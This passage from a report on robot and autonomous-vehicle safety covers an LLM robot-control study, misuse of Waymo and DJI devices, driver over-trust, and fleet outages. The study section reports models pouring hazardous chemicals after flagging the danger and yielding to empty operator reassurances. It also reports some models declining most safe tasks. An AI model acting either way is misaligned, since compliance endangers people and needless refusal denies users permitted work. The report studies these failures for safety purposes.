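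*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested accidental misuse, in which the operator makes an ordinary request and overlooks a hazard. For example, the operator asks the robot to pour leftovers into a waste beaker that holds acid, but one of the leftovers is bleach. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in a chat to 47% with a simulated arm. The rise came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase.

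In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. When a model declined, a scripted operator insisted, giving up to three reassurances that added no information about the hazard. The models then complied in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when controlling a robot, mostly after the first reassurance.

Alt also gave the robots tasks they could complete safely by another route, such as emptying a beaker into a disinfectant jar instead of the sink. The table shows the results for robot control, with 200 runs per model.

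| Model | Acted unsafely | Finished safely | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |

The two GPT models did no harm here, but they also completed little of the work. They failed to finish 20% and 28% of the tasks that had no hazard, though the simulator caused some of those failures.

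GPT-6 Astra's caution in Alt's tests is hard to reconcile with Grover's results, since Alt adapted one of the tasks from Grover's knife test. A likely reason for the difference is the program that connects the model to the robot. Alt's version let the model speak to the operator and stop at any point. Grover's version included an instruction to work towards the user's goal, and the model could stop only if the robot could not achieve that goal. Neither researcher varied this feature on its own, so the explanation is untested. If it is right, a buyer can't rely on a model's refusal rate measured on a different robot.

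### Customers and owners who exceed normal use

In July 2025, about 50 people each ordered a Waymo to a dead-end street near San Francisco's Coit Tower at dusk, according to Hoodline (2025). The organiser, Riley Walz, called it a denial-of-service attack, in which a service is flooded with requests until it stops working. Carscoops reports that the cars left after about ten minutes and that each no-show cost $5, so the prank cost participants about $250 in total. Fortune (2026) reports that Waymo responded to the build-up of cars by disabling rides until the next morning.

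Those orders were all valid, so checking individual customers would have found nothing wrong. Limiting how many cars may head for one street would have worked better, but it would also inconvenience a crowd leaving a concert unless the company spread the pick-up points over several streets.

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to other people's robot vacuums while trying to steer his own DJI Romo with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that his credentials gave access to live cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes.

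DJI's response supports Azdoufal's account. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reports that the company said it was patching the vulnerabilities. The servers had checked that Azdoufal was a real customer but not which vacuum belonged to him. An honest owner could therefore get into other people's vacuums with his own password, while the Ecovacs intruders had needed stolen ones.

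### Over-trust in driver assistance

Most of the evidence on accidental misuse comes from partial automation in cars, which steers and controls speed while the driver has to watch the road. Drivers over-trust such a system when they rely on it for more than it can do. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). The survey sampled 600 active users (Claims Journal, *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving*, 2022). The gap between brands suggests that design or marketing affects trust, though different cars also attract different drivers.

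Drivers' behaviour matches their survey answers. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 people who drove a Volvo ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more with the automation on than off. A group of them with the latest software was distracted more than 30% of the time.

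In one study, 14 people new to automation drove a Tesla for a total of about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. By the fourth week, first reminders were 26% more frequent per mile, while escalated warnings had fallen by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, and they looked away around the alerts more often than they had at first. About half of the warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel, which gave drivers good reason to treat them as a nuisance.

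These are small samples, but crash records show similar inattention. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 109 crashes into something ahead had enough data to show how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, it was at least five seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 156 metres in five seconds, while a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 120 metres to stop.

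The review covers only crashes, so it can't show how often drivers with Autopilot look away without crashing, or whether they crash more often than other drivers. NHTSA also warned that Tesla did not learn of every crash.

### Mode confusion

An attentive driver can also be wrong about whether the automation is steering. *Adaptive automation* defines mode confusion as believing that the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups riding in a Tesla Model X, eight groups (44%) discussed problems with the design. One driver thought Autopilot had steered through a winding stretch, then realised that it was off.

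NHTSA's detailed review of 446 of the crashes found 55 in which the driver had apparently cancelled the automatic steering without noticing. On these cars, turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. The car drifted out of its lane but kept its speed, which made it feel as if nothing had changed. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds later.

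Some other carmakers let the driver steer without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Owners whose cars allowed this shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. What owners say they would do is weaker evidence than how they drive. Shared steering also removes one cause of mode confusion, because a small correction no longer switches the system off.

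### What regulators found after the fixes

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stricter attention checks, larger warnings, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as having the update.

An installed fix may not work. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine of the cars hit something ahead, six lost grip, and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled the steering. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in the timing of the first warnings before and after the update.

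The remedy for mode confusion was an optional setting that makes an accidental override also cancel the cruise control, so the car slows down and the driver notices. On cars already sold, the owner had to turn the setting on in a menu, and drivers could turn it off again while driving.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem. To tell whether it helped, NHTSA would need the miles driven with and without the update, which it asked Tesla to provide. More recently, CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how often this happens, because people choose what to post, and some could be staged.

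Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, missed distracted drivers even though it monitored them with a camera. In early 2024, two Fords using it hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer. If such a timer allowed five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for half a second would never trigger it, despite watching the road only 11% of the time. The system also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that Ford count short distractions over a longer period.

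### Protections and what they cost proper users

Each protection works against particular kinds of misuse, and most of the cost falls on people who use the product properly.

| Protection | Half | Misuse it addresses | Burden on proper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | Both | Reduces the harm from most kinds | Slower trips, weaker grip |
| Physical interlock | Physical | Starting in an unsafe condition, such as with a door open | A faulty switch blocks a safe trip |
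| Geofence | Virtual | Use in the wrong place | Nearby addresses lose service |
| Driver monitoring | Both | Inattention and sleep | False alarms, a camera on the driver |
| Role-based permissions | Virtual | Use of machines or functions that belong to someone else | Delay when the right person is away |
| Refusal layer outside the model | Virtual | Harmful orders to a robot | Refusal of harmless orders |
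| Clear display of the current mode | Both | Mode confusion | More lights and sounds |

**Speed limits** are useful because they work regardless of the user's motive. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets owners move a car a short distance with a phone. Claims Journal's *US Ends Probe into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes but no injuries or deaths, because most were low-speed bumps into objects such as parked cars and garage doors. The low speed limit reduced the harm from owners' mistakes. In the Philadelphia crash involving Ford's BlueCruise, the car was travelling at 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone, so it had 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. BlueCruise allowed drivers to set a cruising speed up to 20 miles an hour above the posted limit.

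**Interlocks** need a default for when a robot has no valid instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that the robot should then hold still, and that current vision-language-action (VLA) models do not represent whether anyone has given them a task. A physical enable switch, which the operator holds down while the robot moves, would enforce this default without relying on the model. Holding the switch would be tiring on a long job, and the switch would be useless for a robot that works without an operator.

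**Geofences** can restrict where a driving mode works, as well as where a vehicle can go. The NTSB criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits. Blocking it there would require a map that includes roadworks set up the night before, and drivers would have to take over more often.

Permissions should specify the machine and the function as well as the person. That would have stopped Azdoufal's token from giving access to other people's vacuums. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a robot accepts only signed missions and rejects an order if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired or the checker fails. Work is lost when the network is down, but a few emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for help, can stay available without a new signature. These measures do not prevent an authorised person from giving a bad order.

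A refusal layer has to cover that case. Grover's check adds only one question before the robot first moves, but the model that controls the robot also answers that question. If the model doesn't recognise a hazard, both the robot and the check will miss it. The check raised no false alarms in a test with only 15 harmless orders, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Grover has not yet run the check in a live robot.

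*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) puts fixed rules outside the model. A program checks conditions before and after every action, and the model can't restart the robot once the program halts it. A rule such as "never pour bleach into a container that holds acid" would have prevented many of the failures that Alt saw, where the model had information about the danger but poured anyway. But someone has to write each rule and keep records of what every container holds. It is probably best to use fixed rules for known severe hazards and ask a model a separate question about the rest.

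Visual mode displays fail when the driver is looking elsewhere. *Adaptive automation* reports this problem with a dashboard status bar. A change of mode should therefore produce a sound, a vibration or a noticeable slowing of the car. But if every minor change makes a noise, drivers may learn to silence it without looking at the road, as some did with the Tesla reminders.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

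Safety engineers define "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the maker did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Designers have to anticipate what ordinary people will do when tired, curious, hurried or bored, and make harm from it unlikely rather than rely on a warning in the manual. NHTSA applied this concept when it closed its Autopilot investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

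The designers of the delivery drone can consider how each person with legitimate access might misuse it. For example, a packer in a hurry will sometimes load more than the 5-pound limit. A scale in the loading bay could prevent this by blocking take-off when the load is too heavy. The scale would cost little, but it would delay orders when it needs recalibrating.

Customers will walk out to meet the drone, and some will try to catch the parcel. Releasing it from 13 feet keeps most people away from the propellers, but a 5-pound parcel dropped from that height lands at about 20 miles an hour and could injure someone. The drone should therefore check the ground with its camera and hold the parcel while a person or animal is below, even though some deliveries will fail, for example when a dog stays on the lawn.

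Someone in the operations centre will be tempted to use a drone's live video to look into a neighbour's garden. Restricting the video to the flight coordinator on duty and logging each use would deter most of this. The restriction would also delay a colleague who needs the video in an emergency, so the system could grant immediate access and require an explanation afterwards. The coordinator also needs to know whether a drone is waiting for an instruction or about to resume its route by itself, and mode confusion is foreseeable if both states look the same on the screen.

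Past cases add to the kinds of misuse a company should foresee. Since the Waymo prank, a drone company can no longer dismiss 50 simultaneous orders to one garden as far-fetched. The foreseeability test still has limits, because no reasonable design prevents someone from taking a drone apart and rewiring its motors, even though this is foreseeable in a loose sense.

### Responsibility between maker and user

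Whatever the law requires, makers have a serious case for putting responsibility on users. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was speeding through a work zone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, according to Newsday. She made those choices, and no company can supervise every customer. Extra restrictions also burden careful users with more false alarms and more cameras. If makers were responsible for every misuse, they might withdraw features that help people.

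Users can reply that the maker designed the situation. Attention fades when a machine does most of the work, even if people are told to concentrate. The maker can see patterns across the fleet that no single driver can, and correct them with an update. It also had better options. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak attention checks with permissive automation, and noted that the name "Autopilot" may encourage too much trust, while competitors generally used more modest words such as "assist".

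The makers' argument is stronger when the misuse is deliberate, and the users' argument is stronger when it is a habit that many ordinary people fall into. The NTSB divided the causes of the Philadelphia crash in roughly this way, naming the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause and Ford's poor control of speed as a contributing factor. Someone who covers a cabin camera to sleep should carry most of the blame if the maker has made this reasonably hard to do. Azdoufal should carry almost none, because customers can't be expected to know that a company's servers will give them access to other people's homes.

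Robots that take spoken orders make it harder to tell intentional misuse from accidental misuse, because an operator who insists on an order may not have understood the danger. Alt suggests requiring operators to acknowledge the specific hazard before they can override the robot. A laboratory worker, for example, would have to confirm that the beaker contains acid before the robot pours in the bleach. Most people would stop at that point, and the log would be evidence that anyone who continued had known the risk.

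## Case reports of accidents, disasters and lost infrastructure

A fleet can also fail when everyone is using it properly. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left driverless taxis waiting at junctions for human help. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the road one evening. Also in March, drone strikes in the Gulf disabled data centres that banks and other businesses relied on.

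A single case proves that a failure is possible, and a good record of the order of events can rule out some causes. But one case says little about how often the failure happens. If something has happened once in five years, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about once in 200 years to slightly more than once a year. A case also can't show that a later repair works, because testing the repair would take another blackout or strike.

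| Link | San Francisco | Wuhan | The Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Substation fire | "System failure", cause unclear | Drone strikes |
| Physical effect | Dark traffic lights, then stationary cars | Cars stationary in live lanes | Fire, water and structural damage, no power |
| Virtual effect | Requests for help outran staff | Possibly a lost network link | Storage and databases lost two of three zones |
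| Response | Waymo suspended rides and sent cars to depots | Police helped passengers out, and Baidu suspended the service | Amazon told customers to move elsewhere |
| Recovery | Next day in most areas | Gradual | Many months, with some data lost for good |
| Change | Outage alerts and a way to mark blacked-out areas | China paused new permits | Customers left the region |

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

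A fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go and had to wait for the answer. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes videos of cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on.

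Waymo (2026) gave the most detailed timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Waymo reported that the first traffic signals went dark at noon, more than two hours before dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation, so the earliest outages may have had a cause other than the fire there. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to bring some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. The cars still on the road had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when their requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed them the next day, except where the power was still off.

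SFCTA put the number of stalled robotaxis at "over 1500", while later reports refer to nearly 1,600 stops. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA therefore seems to have counted stops as cars. The average was 1.9 stops per car, although some cars probably made several and others none.

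Even the correct total of 1,593 stops may include some that were not at dark signals. The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the car cannot proceed without outside help, and Waymo says that its total may also include waits in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The company reports the place and length of the stops to the commission but claims confidentiality for these details, so the city and the public cannot check how many stops blocked a junction.

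More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Fewer than 4%, or 63.7 stops, remain, so at most 63 ended with someone collecting the car. This agrees with SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA, the city's transport agency, filed for itself and the city's emergency services, rounds 63.7 up to "as many as 64". Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

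### Effects on the emergency services

The blackout was already stretching the emergency services. SFMTA reports that 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and that the fire department had 801 calls in 24 hours instead of 507. Most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Fire department records identify three incidents in which a Waymo got in the way:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other crews in.
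- Dispatchers sent an ambulance out at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 p.m., dispatchers sent crews to another fire and sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo blocked a later one. A dispatcher who called the hotline at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

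Waymo's hotline was a second bottleneck. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were handling over 40% more emergency calls than usual at the time, so the delays took staff time away from people who had nothing to do with Waymo's cars.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. In its filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but SFMTA found at least four such incidents. The city's figure is more credible because its crews moved the cars, but it is probably still too low, since staff recorded the incidents in passing while they dealt with the blackout.

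SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six in all of the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. The sevenfold rise is far more than chance would explain. But SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars can be hard to separate from those of the blackout, and the city did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

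### How a queue of requests outruns its staff

Remote assistance works because cars rarely need it at the same moment. A blackout removes that independence, as a shared cause does with backup sensors. Suppose requests arrive at a rate of λ a minute and c people answer them, each taking s minutes per request. Staff can then answer c/s requests a minute. When λ is higher than that, the backlog after t minutes is:

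cars waiting = (λ − c/s) × t

A newly stopped car then waits for the cars ahead of it:

waiting time = cars waiting ÷ (c/s)

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, because Waymo has not disclosed how many people were on duty that evening. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives only a worldwide figure for February 2026, when about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to SFCTA, company representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at a city hearing two weeks later, on 2 March.

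Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes one person a minute, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day, six requests arrive each minute. During the blackout, 14 arrive each minute for an hour, roughly the time between the surge in San Francisco and the suspension of rides. The rate then returns to six a minute.

| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that stops now |
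|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 60 minutes, when the surge ends | 240 | 24 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0 | Seconds |

Five minutes into the surge, every newly stopped car waits long enough to meet the regulator's definition of a stoppage. The delays last twice as long as the surge because staff can clear the backlog only as fast as their spare capacity allows. The city's records fit this pattern. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, while cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark junctions.

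Normal operation gives little warning of such a surge. Under the standard assumptions of random arrivals and variable handling times, ten people keep the average wait below two seconds at six requests a minute. At 9.5 requests a minute the average wait is about 100 seconds, and at ten it grows without limit. A company that watched only its average wait could therefore believe it had plenty of staff until shortly before they could no longer keep up.

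In the same example, some remedies work much better than others:

| Change | Most cars waiting | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 24 minutes |
| Two extra staff | 120 | 10 minutes |
| An alert after ten minutes leads to a change that halves requests | 40 | 4 minutes |
| Staff take 40 seconds per request instead of 60 | Almost none | Seconds |

Sorting requests by urgency changes who waits, but does not shorten the queue. At the peak, a car that blocks an ambulance waits 24 minutes if staff answer the oldest request first, but only about six seconds for one of the ten staff to be free if they answer the most urgent first.

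The example leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car cannot send another request, so the size of the fleet limits the backlog. But a stopped car can block others, which then also need help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking one another and argued that staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

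Before Waymo gave its account, Smith had considered other explanations, such as a loss of wireless service or cars rejecting the advice they received. The filing supports the explanation that requests were backed up in a queue. The same cars crossed dark signals all afternoon without notable trouble and began to get stuck when requests rose, which suggests a shortage of capacity rather than a basic inability to handle the junctions.

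This explanation does not account for darkness. The sun set in San Francisco at about 4:54 that afternoon, minutes before the surge, and the streetlights were out in much of the affected area. Darkness may have lowered the driving software's confidence and so caused part of the surge. Waymo could test this by comparing requests per unpowered traffic signal before and after sunset, but it has not published those figures. If darkness was a major cause, the cars could get through a similar blackout on a summer afternoon without trouble even if the repairs had not worked.

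### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo said in its December statement that it had designed the confirmation requests for its early deployment, when caution made sense, and that the policy had worked during smaller outages. The company has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo apologised at the March hearing and described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency.

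These fixes make sense for a repeat of the same event, but a car that requests confirmation less often will sometimes enter a junction when a person would have told it to wait. The changes would also help less in a different emergency. After an earthquake, cars might request confirmation about rubble, crowds or closed bridges instead of dark traffic signals, and the phone network might be down as well.

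Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless-car safety, said that designers often program such cars to stop and ask for help when uncertain, and that too many did so at once during the blackout, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Koopman said an earthquake would have been a real problem and called the blackout "just a shot across the bow". He and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size to ensure that operators can handle large-scale failures, according to LexisNexis (2025).

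The queue example supports a rule based on fleet size, because a constant staffing ratio doesn't keep the effect on a city constant. If a company has ten times as many cars and staff, each stopped car waits just as long, but ten times as many cars block the streets.

Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. The hotline record supports the city's position. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers called the same line five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on it without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. That the hotline failed again during the blackout suggests that voluntary improvement had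 been too slow.

The number of remote staff matters more than their location. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, and that Senator Markey asked the national road-safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 milliseconds for those in the United States. The extra 100 milliseconds makes no practical difference to a car that is stationary for several minutes.

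Smith's more basic objection was to how these cars are classified. On the industry's standard scale, a level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Smith says a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over. For four years, Smith has pushed for the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. These would be useful because a car stopped in the middle of a junction can meet a loose definition and still block an ambulance.

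Waymo's cars later had trouble with closed motorway lanes, another unusual road condition that involved no attacker. In November 2026, the company issued a recall over the problem, and California imposed a motorway ban. A closed lane, like the crane at Tolleson, can make an accurate map wrong within hours. A ban removes the danger at once but also all the benefit of using the motorway, while a recall helps only if the repair works.

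### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began to receive calls at about 9 p.m. about stopped cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to EVMagz. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, The Express Tribune (2026) reported from Reuters. Some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of stationary cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Police reported no injuries.

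The reports from the following days do not establish a cause. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed a network problem before Baidu had issued an official explanation. In TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), industry analysts suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the driving software had triggered a "safe stop" in every car.

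The two causes the analysts suggested need different fixes. If the cars stopped as designed after losing their link to the cloud, the onboard software needs to be able to find the roadside without the link. If that software was itself faulty, nobody should rely on it to pull over, and the car needs a separate fallback controller. A single car's log could probably settle which cause is right by showing whether the link failed before the brakes came on.

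Either way, a stop that would be reasonable for one car was dangerous for a fleet. Ordinary reliability figures do not measure this risk. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car stalls for half an hour once in 100 days. If the stalls are independent, ten happen each day on average, and the chance that any car is stuck at a random moment is about one in five. If a shared fault causes them, all 1,000 cars stop together once in 100 days. The average per car is the same in both cases, but a recovery service that can move ten cars an hour would easily handle the independent stalls and would need more than four days to clear the shared one.

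Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan and then resumed it gradually, according to TechNode. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that the national response was to stop issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles and pause approvals for pilot projects across China. Share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies fell.

The pause on new permits also affected companies whose cars had not failed. That is defensible while the cause is unknown, because their cars may depend on the cloud in the same way. However, existing cars stay on the road, so the pause limits how much the risk can grow but does not reduce the current risk. Requiring every company to show that its cars can pull over without a network connection would have directly addressed one suspected cause.

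### The Gulf, March 2026

In early March, Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states in retaliation for US and Israeli attacks, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it.

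Amazon designed its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides the cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. It defines a zone as one or more separate data centres with backup power and networking. The UAE region has three zones. A customer who keeps a full copy of their system in each zone should be able to keep operating if a fire or flood destroys one of them.

The zones in a region lie within about 100 kilometres of one another so that their copies of the data can stay synchronized. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond, so a message takes one millisecond to cross 100 kilometres and return. If the other copy were 5,000 kilometres away, each update would take at least 50 milliseconds. But this closeness also means that attacks in a single war could reach every zone, since long-range attack drones can fly well over 1,000 kilometres.

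Losing two zones is much worse than losing one because many databases use a quorum, a rule that accepts a change only when more than half of the copies confirm it. With three copies, one in each zone, the database can lose a zone and still have a majority. If two zones fail, the remaining copy has no way to detect whether the other two are gone or have only lost contact with it and are still accepting changes together. It stops accepting changes because continuing alone could split the database into two conflicting versions. Five copies could survive the loss of two, as long as they were in five places that one attacker could not reach.

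ClickHouse, a database company with customers in the UAE region, logged both stages. After the first strike, about a third of its servers there were unavailable, and the service slowed but kept working. When the second zone failed, its databases lost their quorum, so they could not accept new data and customers could at best read existing data. The company's monitoring tools in the region were also affected, so its engineers could see less of the problem as it got worse.

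The first notice in AWS's incident log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), came at 12:51 UTC on 1 March and described an unspecified problem. AWS soon called it a "localized power issue", and almost five hours after the first notice it said that objects had struck the building and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators, which protect a data centre when the grid fails but not when firefighters need everything switched off. Water from the firefighting caused more damage at some of the sites.

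AWS confirmed the loss of the second UAE zone at 06:46 UTC on 2 March, 18 hours after that first notice. In between, it advised customers to use the region's other zones. This is the right advice for a power cut, which leaves the other zones as safe as before, but it can be wrong during an attack. Anyone who moved work into the zone that failed next had to move it again. Another region was a safer choice from the start, but AWS did not say publicly that drones were responsible until about 35 hours after its first notice.

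In eighteen hours, a customer could copy only about 80 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A small company could get all its data out, but one with many times 80 terabytes would need to have a copy somewhere else already.

The surviving UAE zone was less independent of the other two than its design would suggest. Its existing servers kept running, but customers could not start new ones because the software that starts them was shared across the whole region. The loss of two zones also disrupted the web console and command-line tools that customers use to control their servers, which made it harder to move work out of the damaged zones. AWS restored some of these functions with software changes before it had repaired any building.

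Amazon's estimates of how long the repairs would take turned out to be far too short:

| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers in the UAE region |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery is "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No way to restore data held only in the first zone hit, and no date for the rest |

The early estimates were made in good faith for a power failure. They were unreliable in a war, where engineers may have to wait for permission to enter a building that someone may attack again. An operator who decided on 1 March to wait a few hours for recovery would have had to wait beyond the start of autumn.

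AWS's Bahrain region lost its zones more slowly than its UAE region, which gave customers time to move. The first zone failed on 2 March and the second in April, and AWS says most customers had moved by then. The company has since concluded that it cannot restore data held only in Bahrain, because the damage exceeded what a service spread over several zones can withstand. Bahrain and the UAE are more than 400 kilometres apart, yet the same conflict damaged both regions within a day. AWS recommended that customers move to Europe, the United States or Asia Pacific.

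The same log describes a less severe failure, a software fault in one of Amazon's three Tokyo zones in November 2026. It lasted less than six hours, and servers that were already running continued to work. Availability zones are designed to handle a fault like this, in a single zone, but the Gulf strikes show that three zones close together offer little protection against an enemy who can choose where to strike next.

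Customers have mostly responded by leaving. ClickHouse moved its customers out and no longer offers the UAE region. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have hinted at building data centres underground, and that nearby drone defences are another option. Both would be expensive, and neither would help if the fire service had to cut the power again. Keeping a current copy of the data on another continent is cheaper and would have preserved the data that customers in Bahrain lost.

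The published accounts mention disrupted banking but no vehicle that stopped because of the strikes. A delivery company that kept its orders, maps and flight plans only in the UAE region would have lost them all. Its drones in the air could have landed, since flight control has to stay on board, but the company could not have sent them out again, even with every aircraft, battery and landing site undamaged.

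## Designing both sets of protections together

Attackers can combine physical and virtual methods, and they can learn from the defences they have already met. Bagchi and colleagues give Ukraine's electricity grid as an example. Ukraine made the grid much more resilient after malware disrupted it in 2015, and it held up surprisingly well early in the war. In 2024 and 2025, attackers used what they had learned from the earlier defences to coordinate large cyber-attacks with strikes on gas, hydroelectric and thermal power. Generating capacity fell to about a third of its pre-invasion level. Heavier bombardment alone might have done much of this damage, so the case doesn't show how much combining the two methods added.

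Most engineers still work on safety and security separately. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, a 2019 paper, describes the two kinds of work as mostly independent throughout a system's development. It adds that a safety argument that ignores security deserves little confidence.

### Hazard analysis and threat analysis

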